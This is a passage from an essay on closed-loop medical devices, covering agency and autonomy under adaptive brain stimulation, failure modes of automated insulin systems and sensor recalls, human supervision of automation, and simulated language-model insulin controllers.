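| The patient moves as well as before, but cannot tell when the stimulation is changing and starts to doubt that she is the one moving | Sense of agency falls | She still acts for her own reasons and wants the treatment |
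| The clinic sets limits that the patient would reject, and she cannot change them | Autonomy falls | She moves well and her movements feel like hers |

Richter would instead describe these cases in terms of autonomy, which he divides into operational, strategic and moral levels. These correspond roughly to carrying out an action, weighing the options and taking responsibility. In his view, autonomy comes before agency, because a movement is an action only if the person can take a stand on it. Schönau and colleagues, whose work he builds on, hold that agency comes first and makes autonomy possible. The dispute is partly about terminology, since what Richter calls operational autonomy is close to what others call agency. His levels are still useful because a patient can hand the lower ones to a machine and keep the moral one, much as an insulin user chooses a target and leaves the dosing to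 the pump.

Tesink and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which a device stimulates neurons so that a person forms the intention to wave, and the intention then moves her arm in the usual way. She would feel that she had waved. They count this as an exercise of her agency, but that is doubtful if agency means acting for one's own reasons. Present adaptive stimulators do nothing this specific and only raise or lower an electrical current.

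### Grief at a funeral

The best-known example is based on a real event, which Klein and colleagues reported in a 2016 study of people with stimulators for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). A woman receiving constant stimulation for depression attended a funeral after her clinicians had programmed the device. Participants predicted that closed-loop devices would cause more trouble if they kept mood steady and prevented ordinary emotions, such as sadness at a funeral.

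Lavazza turned the event into a closed-loop case, which might run as follows. The device records brain activity that tends to accompany worsening depression in this patient and compares it with a threshold set by a clinician. At a close friend's funeral, her grief produces similar activity, which crosses the threshold. The device increases stimulation and the sadness fades. The woman says something out of place, and the other mourners find her cold. She then realises that she is not really sad about her friend.

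Every component has worked as its designers intended, but they were wrong about what the signal meant. A researcher interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) described the reverse error. A patient with OCD is enjoying a family wedding, the device misclassifies this as hypomania (abnormally raised mood), and the patient's symptoms return during the celebration.

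Both errors come from setting a fixed target for something that should vary. A device should not hold a runner's blood pressure at its resting value, and mood should also change with events. In the toy model, a stimulator that holds mood at one level opposes the patient's own response to her loss. Another of the researchers asked what the set point should be, since having no tremor is plainly normal but it is much less clear how much anxiety is normal.

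A slower device could avoid some of these mistakes. Suppose a marker of low mood is 2 on an ordinary day, 6 on each day of a depressive relapse and 10 on a day of intense grief (the numbers are invented), and the device responds only when the average of the past 14 days exceeds 4. One day of grief raises the average to about 2.6 and three days raise it to 3.7, so the patient can attend a funeral without triggering the device. A relapse crosses the threshold on the eighth day. But a fourth day of intense grief also crosses it, and mourning can last for months. The patient also waits a week for help with a real relapse, losing much of the speed that makes a closed loop attractive.

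She could instead announce the funeral to the device, as the user of a hybrid insulin loop announces a meal. One of the researchers says patients in these trials can use a controller to return to conventional stimulation at any time. That might not be enough, since the original case involved conventional stimulation, and she might need to turn the device down or off. Some researchers hesitate to give patients this much control when the electrodes are in the brain's reward circuit, as in treatment for OCD, because they might misuse it.

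The woman at the funeral lacks a feeling that would have given her reasons to act differently, for instance to stay longer with the family. Lavazza describes the device as working "against the will" of its user, but she chose to come, and she can still speak and act. Her sense of agency may be undisturbed until she thinks about her behaviour. Whether she has also lost autonomy depends on what she wanted. If she had asked her clinician to keep her steady so that she could give the eulogy, the same stimulation would have served her own purpose.

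Morar and Skorburg (2017), in *Relational Agency*, hold that feeling the right emotions, to the right degree and for the right length of time, is a crucial part of anyone's moral life. If so, the woman's emotional response at the funeral could lack something morally important even if she had agreed to the stimulation.

The closed-loop version is still hypothetical, and this kind of treatment is at an early stage. Researchers have reported a closed loop for depression in one patient, whose symptoms improved quickly and stayed better. Even constant stimulation has had mixed results. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (2026) describes one trial in which 10 of 25 people with treatment-resistant depression improved significantly, and two larger trials that ended early because interim results showed no significant benefit over the control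 groups.

### Out of the loop, and the relational remedy

In *Staying in the Loop*, Goering, Klein and colleagues (2017) argue that a stimulator that adjusts itself may take the person "out of the loop" in areas where conscious control, or at least the appearance of it, is a hallmark of agency. Nobody consciously controls their insulin secretion, so an insulin pump removes no such control. But people do expect some say in how they respond to a friend's death, which is why Goering and colleagues focus mainly on psychiatric devices.

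In *Modulating Agency*, a dissertation on closed-loop stimulation, Brown explains why automatic adjustment could make it harder for people to tell where a feeling came from. People with a conventional stimulator know that it runs all the time unless they switch it off, but those with an adaptive one may not know whether it is acting at a given moment. Even with constant stimulation, one of Klein's participants could no longer tell "what's me and what's the depression, and what's the stimulator".

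Goering and colleagues base their remedy on the observation that nobody acts alone. People rely on friends to talk them through decisions, and on phones and calendars to carry them out. Agency is relational in this sense, and a stimulator can support it as a friend does, by helping the person do what they set out to do. The person's other relationships help keep the device in this supporting role. A husband may notice that his wife has become reckless since her last adjustment, and a clinician can change the settings or reassure her that the device is working properly. *The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* argues that relatives in these trials provide more than psychosocial support.

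Morar and Skorburg accept much of this but think that it understates the risk. People who can strengthen someone's agency can also manipulate that person, and brain stimulation can harm as well as help. Klein's study includes both outcomes. One participant was losing track of who she or he was, while another said "I'm me without depression". Relatives can also make things worse by treating a complaint that might deserve a hearing as a technical fault. A participant complained that whenever she or he felt unwell, the family's answer was "Go get your settings adjusted!"

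Another weakness of the comparison with friends is that a friend who tries to cheer someone up at a funeral can explain why and will usually stop when asked, while a threshold rule can do neither. *Deep brain stimulation and relational agency*, a commentary, summarises Brown's view that stimulators are more than props but less than fellow agents, and that users sometimes have to negotiate with them. In practice, patients mostly negotiate with the people who set the thresholds, so the relational remedy depends on whether patients can reach those people and tell them what is wrong.

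Better information would help. One researcher whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed suggested that the device could alert the patient before turning itself down and let the patient refuse. This might suit changes that happen a few times a day, but it would be useless for changes every few seconds. Another design puts patients back in the loop by letting them trigger the stimulation by deliberately changing their brain activity. They have to learn the technique and decide when to use it, which Brown notes some people would find a burden. Someone with severe depression may not trust their judgement about when they need more stimulation.

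The relational view also raises the question of how closely a device can join with its user before it stops being a separate thing. Tesink and colleagues consider whether the two are separate agents, form one agent, or are sometimes separate and sometimes one. They illustrate the difference with "patient X", who agrees to an implant that will treat depression much as her earlier drugs did. Months later, its learning algorithm begins to stimulate her reward circuits. This averts a depressive episode but makes her euphoric and impulsive, which she never agreed to.

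Tesink and colleagues argue that the device may have violated her right not to have others interfere with her mind if it is a separate moral agent, but not if it is part of her, because people hold such rights against others. In that case, the euphoria would be like a memory that comes to mind unbidden. This seems to be a reason to doubt the view that she and the device are one agent, at least as a guide to protecting patients, because the objection would no longer apply to a device that was more deeply involved in her thinking.

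The argument also assumes that a system can be a moral agent without being conscious, as long as it acts independently, interacts and adapts. Tesink and colleagues acknowledge that many philosophers reject this. Those philosophers can still object to what happened to patient X, because other people allowed the algorithm to do something that her consent did not cover. Who is responsible for what she does while euphoric is a separate question. The stimulators on the market in 2025 had no AI in the implant, so they could not have changed their strategy in this way.

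### What illness and constant stimulation already do

Illness can limit a patient's agency before any device acts on the brain, which these worries can obscure. A person with a severe tremor intends to lift a cup but cannot do it steadily. A person with severe depression may be unable to start anything, or to care about the result. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) considers whether stimulation could restore autonomy that depression has impaired. Agency with a device should therefore be compared with agency under the illness and its other treatments.

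Constant stimulation can cause problems of its own. In Parkinson's disease, surgeons often place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, which helps people hold back a response while they weigh a difficult choice. Stimulating it can weaken this ability and make patients more impulsive. *Closed-Loop Medical Devices Might Reduce Iatrogenic Loss of Autonomous Action Selection* (2017) reaches the opposite conclusion to Goering and colleagues. It argues that if treatment can impair patients' ability to select their own actions (an "iatrogenic", or treatment-caused, loss), a device that stimulates only when needed might impair it less. Similarly, an early study found fewer speech side effects with adaptive than with conventional stimulation.

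The argument is plausible, but one of its own references complicates it. The beta activity that triggers adaptive stimulation in Parkinson's disease also accompanies the deliberate stopping of a movement. A device that suppressed beta whenever it rose could therefore interfere just when the patient was trying to hold back. It might still do less harm overall than one that stimulates continuously. To find out, researchers would need to give the same patients a test of response inhibition under both kinds of stimulation.

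Less stimulation is not always better for agency, either. If an adaptive device lets the current fall too low, the patient can no longer move well enough to carry out their plans.

### What a theory of autonomy can settle

People can agree on all the facts of a case and still disagree about autonomy. Brown discusses a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator let him move but made him manic. He had to choose between living in a psychiatric hospital with it on and living in a nursing home, barely able to move, with it off. He chose to keep it on.

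The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer held that the man had sacrificed his mental competence and autonomy. This follows if autonomy is the ability to understand one's situation and make sound decisions, which mania impairs. On another account, a person is autonomous if they accept their motives and way of life on reflection, in which case his choice supports the view that he was autonomous. Catriona Mackenzie and Mary Walker treat autonomy as a set of skills, such as knowing what one wants, imagining alternatives and correcting mistakes. They worry that stimulation can disrupt these skills so badly that a person can no longer revise their own life story. Brown replies that mania marks the start of psychiatric treatment and further decisions, which the man could still make.

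Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen called for better instruments to detect changes in personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy and self after deep brain stimulation (DBS). In *DBS and Autonomy*, Zuk and Lázaro-Muñoz (2019) support this call but argue that theoretical work should first clarify each concept, starting with autonomy, so that researchers know what their instruments should measure.

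A questionnaire for the Dutch patient could include three questions that measure different things. "Do you feel in control?" measures his sense of agency, and a manic person may answer with an enthusiastic yes. "Do you understand what will happen if the device stays on?" tests his competence. "When you think about it calmly, is this how you want to live?" tests whether he accepts his motives. His answers could all differ. We can use a theory of autonomy to decide which answers are evidence about his autonomy, but not to predict what he will answer, and philosophers have not agreed on which theory to use.

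Some researchers share the patients' confusion. Muñoz and colleagues found that some of those they interviewed did not clearly separate autonomy from the sense of autonomy. Richter adds that a patient may take "autonomy" to mean independence while the interviewer means self-determination.

### What researchers and patients report

Muñoz and colleagues held phone or video interviews with 23 people who worked on trials of adaptive stimulation or similar devices. The interviewees included neurologists, surgeons, psychiatrists, engineers and trial coordinators, and their work covered six disorders. At least two members of Muñoz's team coded each interview independently and then resolved their differences.

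| Concern | Share of the 23 researchers who raised it |
|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 91% |
| Risks and safety | 83% |
| Consent and patients' understanding | 74% |
| Automatic adjustment and programming | 65% |
| Patients' autonomy and control over stimulation | 57% |
| Personality and identity | 30% |

The 57% refers to the 13 people who discussed the subject, whether or not they thought patients were losing autonomy. Some played the concern down because patients trusted the team or could switch to conventional stimulation. Others worried that patients or clinicians would have too much control. The interviewers had also asked directly about automatic adjustment, which made people more likely to mention control. These are informed opinions about what might go wrong, from people who build and test the devices but do not live with them.

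Patients' own accounts come mostly from conventional stimulation. Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, followed people with Parkinson's disease through their treatment. The review *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* lists 52 participants for this study, compared with 6 to 16 for several other interview studies from the same year. As treatment went on, participants wanted less control over the stimulator and felt more in control of their lives. Those whose desire to control the device fell more also tended to gain more of this feeling of control over their lives. Neither change was correlated with improvement in movement. Many participants explained that they trusted the clinical team and saw the treatment as a collaboration.

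This is evidence against Gisquet's 2008 claim that stimulation makes patients lose control in several areas of life. According to *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, that claim set off much of the philosophical writing on the subject. Merner's results fit the relational view better, since participants gained a feeling of control while leaving the settings to people they trusted. But Merner's results measure only the feeling of control, and control over a constant current is easier to hand over than control over one that an algorithm changes. Klein and colleagues also found that most of their psychiatric participants preferred clinicians to have the main control over settings.

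Evidence from adaptive stimulation is thinner. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025) describes eight patients who spent two weeks on constant and two weeks on adaptive stimulation, and rated their symptoms at home. Across the group, overall well-being improved significantly on adaptive stimulation, and movement showed a trend toward improvement. When analysed individually, three of the eight improved significantly on both measures. Six chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, which has some bearing on autonomy because it is a decision about how to live with the device. But all the patients knew which setting they were on, and the study did not measure whether they felt their actions were their own.

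Some newer loops respond to the patient's movements. In three people with essential tremor, which appears when they move, researchers placed electrodes over the brain area that controls the hand and started stimulation when the electrodes detected the beginning of a movement. A 2026 trial in five people timed stimulation to each step. In both designs, the person begins the movement and the device responds, which makes it easier to regard the device as helping with the person's own action. A person can walk well and still feel like an electric doll, so better walking or reaching would show an increase in agency in the sense of what someone can do, but not whether the movements felt like their own.

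A more direct study would switch the same patients between constant and adaptive stimulation without telling them which they were receiving. Researchers could test what the patients were able to do, ask how much their actions felt like their own, and ask whether they accepted the device's settings. With separate results for each, researchers would not have to infer one from another.

### Tremor, glucose and mood

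Goering and colleagues treat brain devices as a special case. Racine, Quintal and Sample (2017), in *Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies on agency*, object that this gives too much weight to the brain. If agency and identity depend on a person's relationships and circumstances, as Goering and colleagues say, then a device anywhere in the body can affect both by changing those circumstances. Racine and colleagues give insulin systems as an example and suggest considering agency when choosing between full automation and a system that accepts some user input.

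The experience of insulin users supports them. The teenager who felt "not really diabetic" was describing a change in how he saw himself, and Sofia's word "dominatrix" describes control as clearly as anything said by a user of a brain implant. Insulin can also affect the brain indirectly, by lowering glucose so far that it impairs thinking. An overdose from a pump can therefore take away a person's agency more completely than a mistimed pulse from a stimulator.

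Several of the researchers in Muñoz's study distinguished between devices by how directly they affect a person's sense of self. One imagined a patient saying that a tremor "doesn't represent me", and contrasted this with mood, anxiety and energy, which the researcher considered closer to a person's core sense of being. Another thought that a cardiac pacemaker affects someone as an individual only very indirectly, if at all, while stimulating reward pathways affects the basic makeup of their personality.

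Diagnosis is a poor guide to whether a device will change a patient's desires and feelings. Pugh notes in *Clarifying the normative significance of apparent personality changes following deep brain stimulation* that some people treated for Parkinson's disease, a movement disorder, have become hypersexual or apathetic. In psychiatric treatment, changing desires and feelings may be the purpose. A clinician who sees apathy after stimulation for a tremor can treat it as a side effect and try to remove it, but a clinician who changes a depressed patient's mood has to decide how much change is enough.

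The table compares the three variables on the points that seem to matter most.

| | Tremor | Glucose | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed target? | Yes, as little as possible | Roughly, with adjustments for exercise or pregnancy | No, because the right mood depends on events |
| Can the user check the result? | Yes, by looking | Yes, with a separate meter | Only partly, because stimulation may affect the judgement |
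| What changes when the device works as intended? | What the person can do | What the person has to do | How the person feels, and so what they have reason to do |

Glucose resembles tremor more than mood in every row of the table, and the difference is sharpest in the second. A person who doubts an insulin pump can check their glucose with a finger-prick test, which works independently of the pump. Checking a mood stimulator means asking whether they feel as they should, and the stimulator may have altered the feeling they rely on to answer. Very low glucose can also cloud the judgement needed to notice it, but this happens when insulin treatment goes wrong. A mood stimulator can cloud a person's judgement of their own mood even when it is working as its designers intended.

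The brain matters here because of what some of its circuits do, so location alone is a poor test of agency, as it was of whether an implant is part of the patient. A stimulator that steadies a hand raises much the same questions as an insulin pump. To pick out the most worrying changes, Morar and Skorburg recommend that studies of stimulation ask specifically about changes in moral character. In experiments by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, people judged that a moral change, such as from generous to stingy, disturbed someone's identity more than a loss of memories or a change in preferences. Morar and Skorburg do not think that this reveals what identity really is.

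Patients may struggle to answer such questions about themselves accurately. If stimulation makes someone less generous, they may think that other people are asking for too much. Researchers would therefore benefit from asking a relative or friend the same questions, and from asking the patient before surgery which changes they would want others to report.

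## How coupled loops fail and who can step in

An automated insulin system doses to control the glucose reading from its sensor, so it controls the patient's actual glucose only while that reading is accurate. A finger-prick test can show that the sensor is wrong, but only if someone has a reason to do one. Until then, the system keeps dosing on the wrong reading.

### A sensor that reads too low

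Suppose a woman with no beta cells is asleep with her glucose at 140 mg/dL. She needs 1 unit of insulin an hour to keep it steady. Each unit lowers it by 40, and every 10 grams of carbohydrate raise it by 40. At 2 a.m. her sensor develops a fault and reads 65, whatever her glucose does. (The numbers are invented.)

1. The algorithm forecasts glucose far below its target, and the pump stops delivering insulin.
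2. The low-glucose alarm wakes her. She eats 15 grams of sugar, which raises her true glucose by about 60.
3. The reading stays at 65, so the pump still delivers nothing, and she may eat more sugar.
4. After three hours she has missed 3 units. As her earlier insulin wears off, this adds about 120 and takes her true glucose to around 320.
5. Short of insulin, her body breaks down fat and produces ketones. If enough of them build up, she develops diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill.

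The loop cannot correct the error because the patient's rising glucose no longer changes the reading. Her own response makes the problem worse because she and the algorithm are acting on the same wrong reading.

This happened on a large scale in 2025, when Abbott (2025) announced on 24 November that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read too low. It traced the fault to one production line, which accounted for about 3 million sensors in the United States, and estimated that about half of these had already expired or been used. Worldwide, Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths that might be connected with the fault. Fifty-seven of the events and none of the deaths were in the United States.

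By 7 January 2026, reports of serious injuries had reached 860, and reported deaths still stood at seven, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. In February the agency put the recall in its most serious class. These reports do not establish that the sensor caused each injury, and calculating the risk per user would require knowing how many people wore a faulty sensor.

The FDA describes only harm that results from patients' own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. It does not discuss harm from an algorithm that wrongly withholds insulin. It mentions connected insulin devices in its advice on finding a sensor's serial number, and describes the sensor as working with connected devices "where the user manually controls actions for therapy decisions".

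*Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue*, a notice from the New Zealand clinic network Pinnacle Health, warns that falsely low readings can make Ypso pumps running CamAPS, which doses insulin automatically, deliver less insulin. Glucose and ketones can then become very high while the sensor shows a low reading. The notice followed reports of severe events, including intensive care admissions with ketoacidosis, though some of those patients may have been dosing their own insulin.

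The recall was slow to reach people. In November 2025, the New Zealand regulator, Medsafe, told clinicians that they need not contact patients, who would have received a message in the sensor's app (*Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)*, 2025). Pinnacle Health later reported that some users had not received or understood the warnings, and that suppliers had probably sent out affected sensors after the recall. Health services then began contacting about 1,800 users. McBeth (2026) reports that Chris James, a Medsafe manager, told a conference in June that alerts sent through apps and devices had created significant gaps.

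### A sensor that reads too high

Suppose the woman's glucose is 110, which is on target, but her sensor reads 170. The algorithm orders 1.5 extra units to remove an apparent excess of 60. Her true glucose falls to 50, low enough to impair her thinking. The sensor reading falls to 110, so the screen shows perfect control and no alarm sounds.

The table gives the true glucose at which a loop would settle if it brought the reading to a target of 110.

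| Size of the fault | Sensor reads too low | Sensor reads too high |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong by 60 mg/dL | 170 | 50 |
| Wrong by a factor of two | 220 | 55 |
| Stuck at one value | Keeps rising until someone intervenes | Keeps falling until a dose limit or a person intervenes |

An error of 60 is almost harmless in one direction and dangerous in the other. Large errors are dangerous in both directions, but they leave different amounts of time to act. Ketoacidosis usually takes hours to develop, whereas an insulin overdose can much more quickly leave someone unable to help themselves.

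Abbott had recalled Libre 3 sensors for falsely high readings in 2024. MedTech Dive quotes the company's estimate that the recall might affect less than 1% of US users, and Medical Device Network notes that the FDA put that recall in its most serious class too. A software fault can also make the pump deliver too much insulin. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, a copy of an agency record, describes a defect that could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose in Tandem pumps running Control-IQ+ with a Dexcom G7 sensor.

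### Insulin that never arrives

Even when the sensor is accurate, insulin may not reach the body because the tube under the skin has kinked or insulin is leaking out. The pump's records then include insulin that the patient never received. Many algorithms subtract active insulin from each new dose, so this error can make later doses too small. At a glucose of 270, with a target of 110, the woman in the example needs 4 units. If the pump has recorded 3 active units that leaked onto her skin, the algorithm calculates a dose of only 1 unit, and some of that may leak as well.

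NDSS, Australia's national diabetes supply scheme, warns that some batches of Omnipod pumps can leak insulin. An Omnipod 5 in automated mode may sound an alert, but the leak can also occur without one. Users may notice damp skin or the smell of insulin, neither of which the system can detect.

Pumps also raise false blockage alarms. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) relays a November notice about some Tandem Mobi pumps that do this and then stop delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts treatment. The false alarm therefore interrupts insulin just as a real blockage would. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem.

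Unlike many machines, an insulin pump is not safe to leave off. Stopping it protects against low glucose for an hour or two, but then becomes dangerous. A pump that stays off until someone responds is therefore safe only if someone responds soon.

### When the signal disappears

If the link between sensor and pump fails, an insulin system usually falls back to delivering a preset background rate. It then works as an ordinary pump, and the user has to manage high and low blood sugar.

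The FDA's nonbinding 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices recommends that manufacturers plan modes for when automatic control is no longer reliable. It also recommends considering whether users will trust the device too much, lose track of what it is doing or lose the skill to take over.

Even a part that is not involved in dosing can interrupt treatment. An iPhone app for Tandem's t:slim X2 pump kept crashing and relaunching, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. Medical Brief's *FDA recall as faulty insulin app crashes* (2025) reports that more than 200 people were injured. A fallback mode in the pump's software cannot work without power. Wireless links also create a risk of deliberate interference, so manufacturers have to guard against attacks as well as accidents.

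Fallback works only if the device can distinguish a missing signal from a reassuring one. Adaptive brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease lower the current when beta power is low, because low beta usually means symptoms are under control. But beta power also appears low when the electrodes fail to pick it up. The stimulator then reduces the current, symptoms return, and it doesn't detect the rise in beta that should make it increase the current again.

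Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a blog post by a patient named Benjamin, describes what seems to be this failure. For several weeks, his stimulator kept dropping to the lowest setting that his clinicians allowed, which suited him when he was asleep but was too low for the day. He moved more slowly, slurred his speech, froze more often and fell a few times. He could not adjust the limits himself, so every small change required a clinic appointment. He eventually switched back to constant stimulation, although he had strongly advocated the adaptive kind.

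This is one person's account, and his disease or medication could have contributed to those weeks. The explanation is still plausible because, as he points out, movement and medication can both lower beta, and it can drop out while symptoms are getting worse. The lower limit kept the current from falling to zero. A higher limit would have protected him better during the day but given him more stimulation than he needed at night. He would like future systems to also use wearable sensors that record tremor and walking. In a note on the post, the neurologist Alfonso Fasano replies that adaptive stimulation can already do more than detect beta.

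### Use outside the tested conditions

A loop can also fail when every part is working, because someone uses it in a way its designers did not plan for. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a hybrid insulin system whose user eats without announcing the meal.

Testing cannot cover every such situation. Trials include only a sample of the ways people live, and mathematical methods that check a controller against many starting conditions at once rely on approximations, which leave some cases uncertain. Ngabonziza and colleagues propose monitoring the system in use and raising an alert when it departs from its normal pattern. To detect missed announcements, they convert glucose and insulin readings into small greyscale images and train a classifier on each patient's data. They had usable data from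 only five patients and 55 snacks, which is too little to establish how the method would perform for other people or larger meals.

### What catches an error

Each safeguard in an insulin system deals with some of these faults and misses others.

| Safeguard | Reading falsely low | Reading falsely high | Signal lost | Tube blocked or leaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose limits | No help, because the pump is giving too little | Cap the overdose | Little help | No help |
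| Fallback mode | Does not start, because there is a signal | Does not start, because there is a signal | Provides a background rate | Cannot get insulin past the fault |
| Alarms | Warn of a low that isn't there | May stay silent while glucose falls | Usually sound | Sometimes sound |
| The person | Can do a finger-prick test | Can do a finger-prick test, if still able to | Can dose by hand | Can replace the tube |

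Most of the automatic safeguards miss a plausible but wrong reading because they use the same sensor as the algorithm. Catching the error requires information from another source, such as a finger-prick test or symptoms, so Abbott advises people to use a blood glucose meter when the sensor doesn't match how they feel. But someone with impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia may feel nothing unusual at 50 mg/dL, and so may not know to check.

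The body's remaining defences do not depend on the device's readings. If glucose falls too low, adrenaline may still prompt the liver to release more glucose, though in long-standing diabetes this response is often weak. If glucose rises well above normal, the kidneys pass some of it into the urine, and the person becomes thirsty. This removes glucose but does not correct the lack of insulin, so ketones continue to build up.

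Alarms can fail too. *Tandem t:slim X2 insulin pumps*, a notice from Pharmac, New Zealand's medicines-buying agency, concerns pumps whose speakers fail. Tandem planned a software update to detect the failure earlier and add persistent vibration.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person in the loop makes each change to the treatment, and nothing happens until they do. A person on the loop sets limits, watches and can intervene, but the treatment continues if they do nothing, so it runs unsupervised if they fall asleep. Someone with a hybrid insulin system is in the loop for meal doses and on the loop for the rest of the day.

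*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what supervision requires. To monitor a system, people need access to the right information, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the skill and authority to act, and an action that would work in the time available.

Automated insulin delivery is one of their worked examples. The patient is the main supervisor from moment to moment, sometimes with help from a parent or school nurse. They can accept a suggested dose, override it, change the target for a while, do a finger-prick test or turn the automation off. The patient's monitoring is supposed to be "continuous and real-time", several times an hour. Clinicians and the manufacturer's engineers supervise over longer periods, for instance by checking at a quarterly review for repeated high glucose after meals.

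Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Psychologists have known this since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. Participants missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Watching an insulin pump is harder in some respects, because it lasts for years and competes with everything else in the person's life. In practice, users check the pump now and then and rely on alarms.

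Relying on a person to step in works for faults that set off an alarm. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes over from a system that has failed or reached its limits, from error detection, in which the person has to recognise that an output is wrong. A lost connection leads to a handover, usually with an alarm, whereas a person has to detect a falsely high reading without any prompt.

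The table applies their requirements to people who might have to supervise a loop.

| Person | Can they notice a problem? | Can they interpret it? | Can they act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin user, awake and practised | Yes, if they look or an alarm sounds | Usually | Yes |
| Insulin user, asleep | Only if something wakes them | Only once fully awake | Only once awake, and perhaps not if glucose is very low |
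| Insulin user, out of practice | Yes | Perhaps not | Perhaps not, if they can no longer work out a dose |
| Patient under anaesthetic | No | No | No |
| Patient with an adaptive stimulator | Often, from their symptoms | Partly | Only within the controls that the clinic allows |

A sleeping person can't monitor a closed-loop device and can step in only if an alarm wakes them. Yet insulin loops often bring the greatest improvement at night, when supervision is weakest. A partner or parent can help if the alarm reaches them, which is one reason for a trial to require a second person in the home. But if the alarm warns of a false low, even an alert parent may give sugar that isn't needed.

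An anaesthetised patient cannot supervise the device, so they can only agree beforehand to let the anaesthetist supervise it for them. An automated sedation system changes the anaesthetist's task from giving drugs to watching a machine give them, the kind of work that Mackworth's volunteers did badly.

Being out of practice is a less obvious problem because the person is awake and may feel confident. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how automation takes over the routine work that keeps people's skills up, then returns control to them when something unusual has happened and they need those skills most. The teenagers who forgot to take insulin for meals after leaving a fully closed loop only had to return to a familiar routine. Someone whose pump fails on holiday may have to work out background insulin and check for ketones for the first time in years. Practising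 with the automation off, or rehearsing a pump failure at the clinic, would preserve some of this skill, though nobody seems to know how much practice is enough.

Whether a person can step in also depends on how quickly the fault does harm. A person usually has a few hours to respond when insulin delivery stops, but perhaps less than one after an insulin overdose. A defibrillator has to shock a dangerous heart rhythm within seconds, often after the patient has lost consciousness. No one can approve that shock in time, so people can usefully supervise the device only by setting it up and reviewing its records afterwards.

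### Language models as controllers

Two research systems from 2026 use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to make dosing decisions. Both have been tried only in simulated patients.

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes LLM-T1D. Sarkar trained two small language models to imitate a controller that had learned to dose insulin by trial and error in a simulator. The training used text descriptions of the patient's glucose, active insulin and recent trend. At each step, the model proposes a dose and gives a reason in plain English.

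The tests used ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents, each on 100 randomised days with 180 grams of carbohydrate and no meal announcements. The comparison was conventional dosing with announced meals and realistic mistakes in carbohydrate counting. "Failure" means glucose went below 40 or above 600 mg/dL. The results for the better language model follow.

| Controller | Adults: time in range | Adults: failure | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: failure |
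|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional dosing, meals announced | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0% |
| Trial-and-error controller | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| Language model | 73.5% | 1.60% | 64.3% | 1.48% |

Sarkar emphasises that the language model beat conventional dosing in adults without needing meal announcements. But its failure rate was more than four times as high, and it did worse on both measures in adolescents. It was safer than the controller it had learned from, and Sarkar thinks this may be because turning doses into text smooths out extreme ones.

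The language model never controls the pump directly. Fixed rules check each dose and reduce any that would take active insulin above the patient's limit. If glucose is below about 100 mg/dL and falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, the rules block everything except background insulin. Another check looks for contradictions, such as a large dose justified by rapidly falling glucose. If it finds one, the system discards the dose, returns to a safe background rate and alerts a person.

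These rules mainly prevent too much insulin, and they rely on the same sensor as the model. If the sensor read falsely low, the model could withhold insulin with a sensible explanation and pass every check. In a review of 100 scenarios, evaluators judged more than 90% of the explanations consistent with the sensor data, but this consistency doesn't help when the data are wrong. The explanations also can't show why the original controller would have chosen the dose, because that controller produced only numbers. Sarkar rightly does not treat the explanations as evidence of safety.

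*DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives general-purpose language models a wider role, letting them operate a simulated pump and sensor. About once an hour, the model chooses one action, such as a dose, a change in background insulin, a finger-prick test, a snack or a new infusion set. It also sets the conditions that would trigger an earlier check, and keeps notes on how the person responds.

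The researchers ran 212 simulated three-day tasks, many with faults like those above. They scored glucose control from 0 to 100, giving half the weight to time spent between about 72 and 144 mg/dL and the rest to avoiding lows and large swings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 and the open-source algorithm OpenAPS scored 71.2. The four other language models scored between 66.3 and 70.6, so any advantage over a conventional algorithm depended on the model.

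Two tasks show how differently the agent could handle a fault. In one, a virtual nine-year-old received insulin for a breakfast she didn't eat and then exercised, while her sensor read falsely high. The agent requested a finger-prick test, which showed 50 mg/dL when the sensor had read about 94. It then gave her sugar. Because of its notes, it checked again the next morning, and on the third day it reduced her insulin in advance. Her glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.5% of the time, compared with 11% with OpenAPS. The agent succeeded by getting information from outside the faulty sensor. In the simulator, though, a finger-prick or a snack happens whenever the agent asks for it, while a real child would have to be awake or have an adult nearby.

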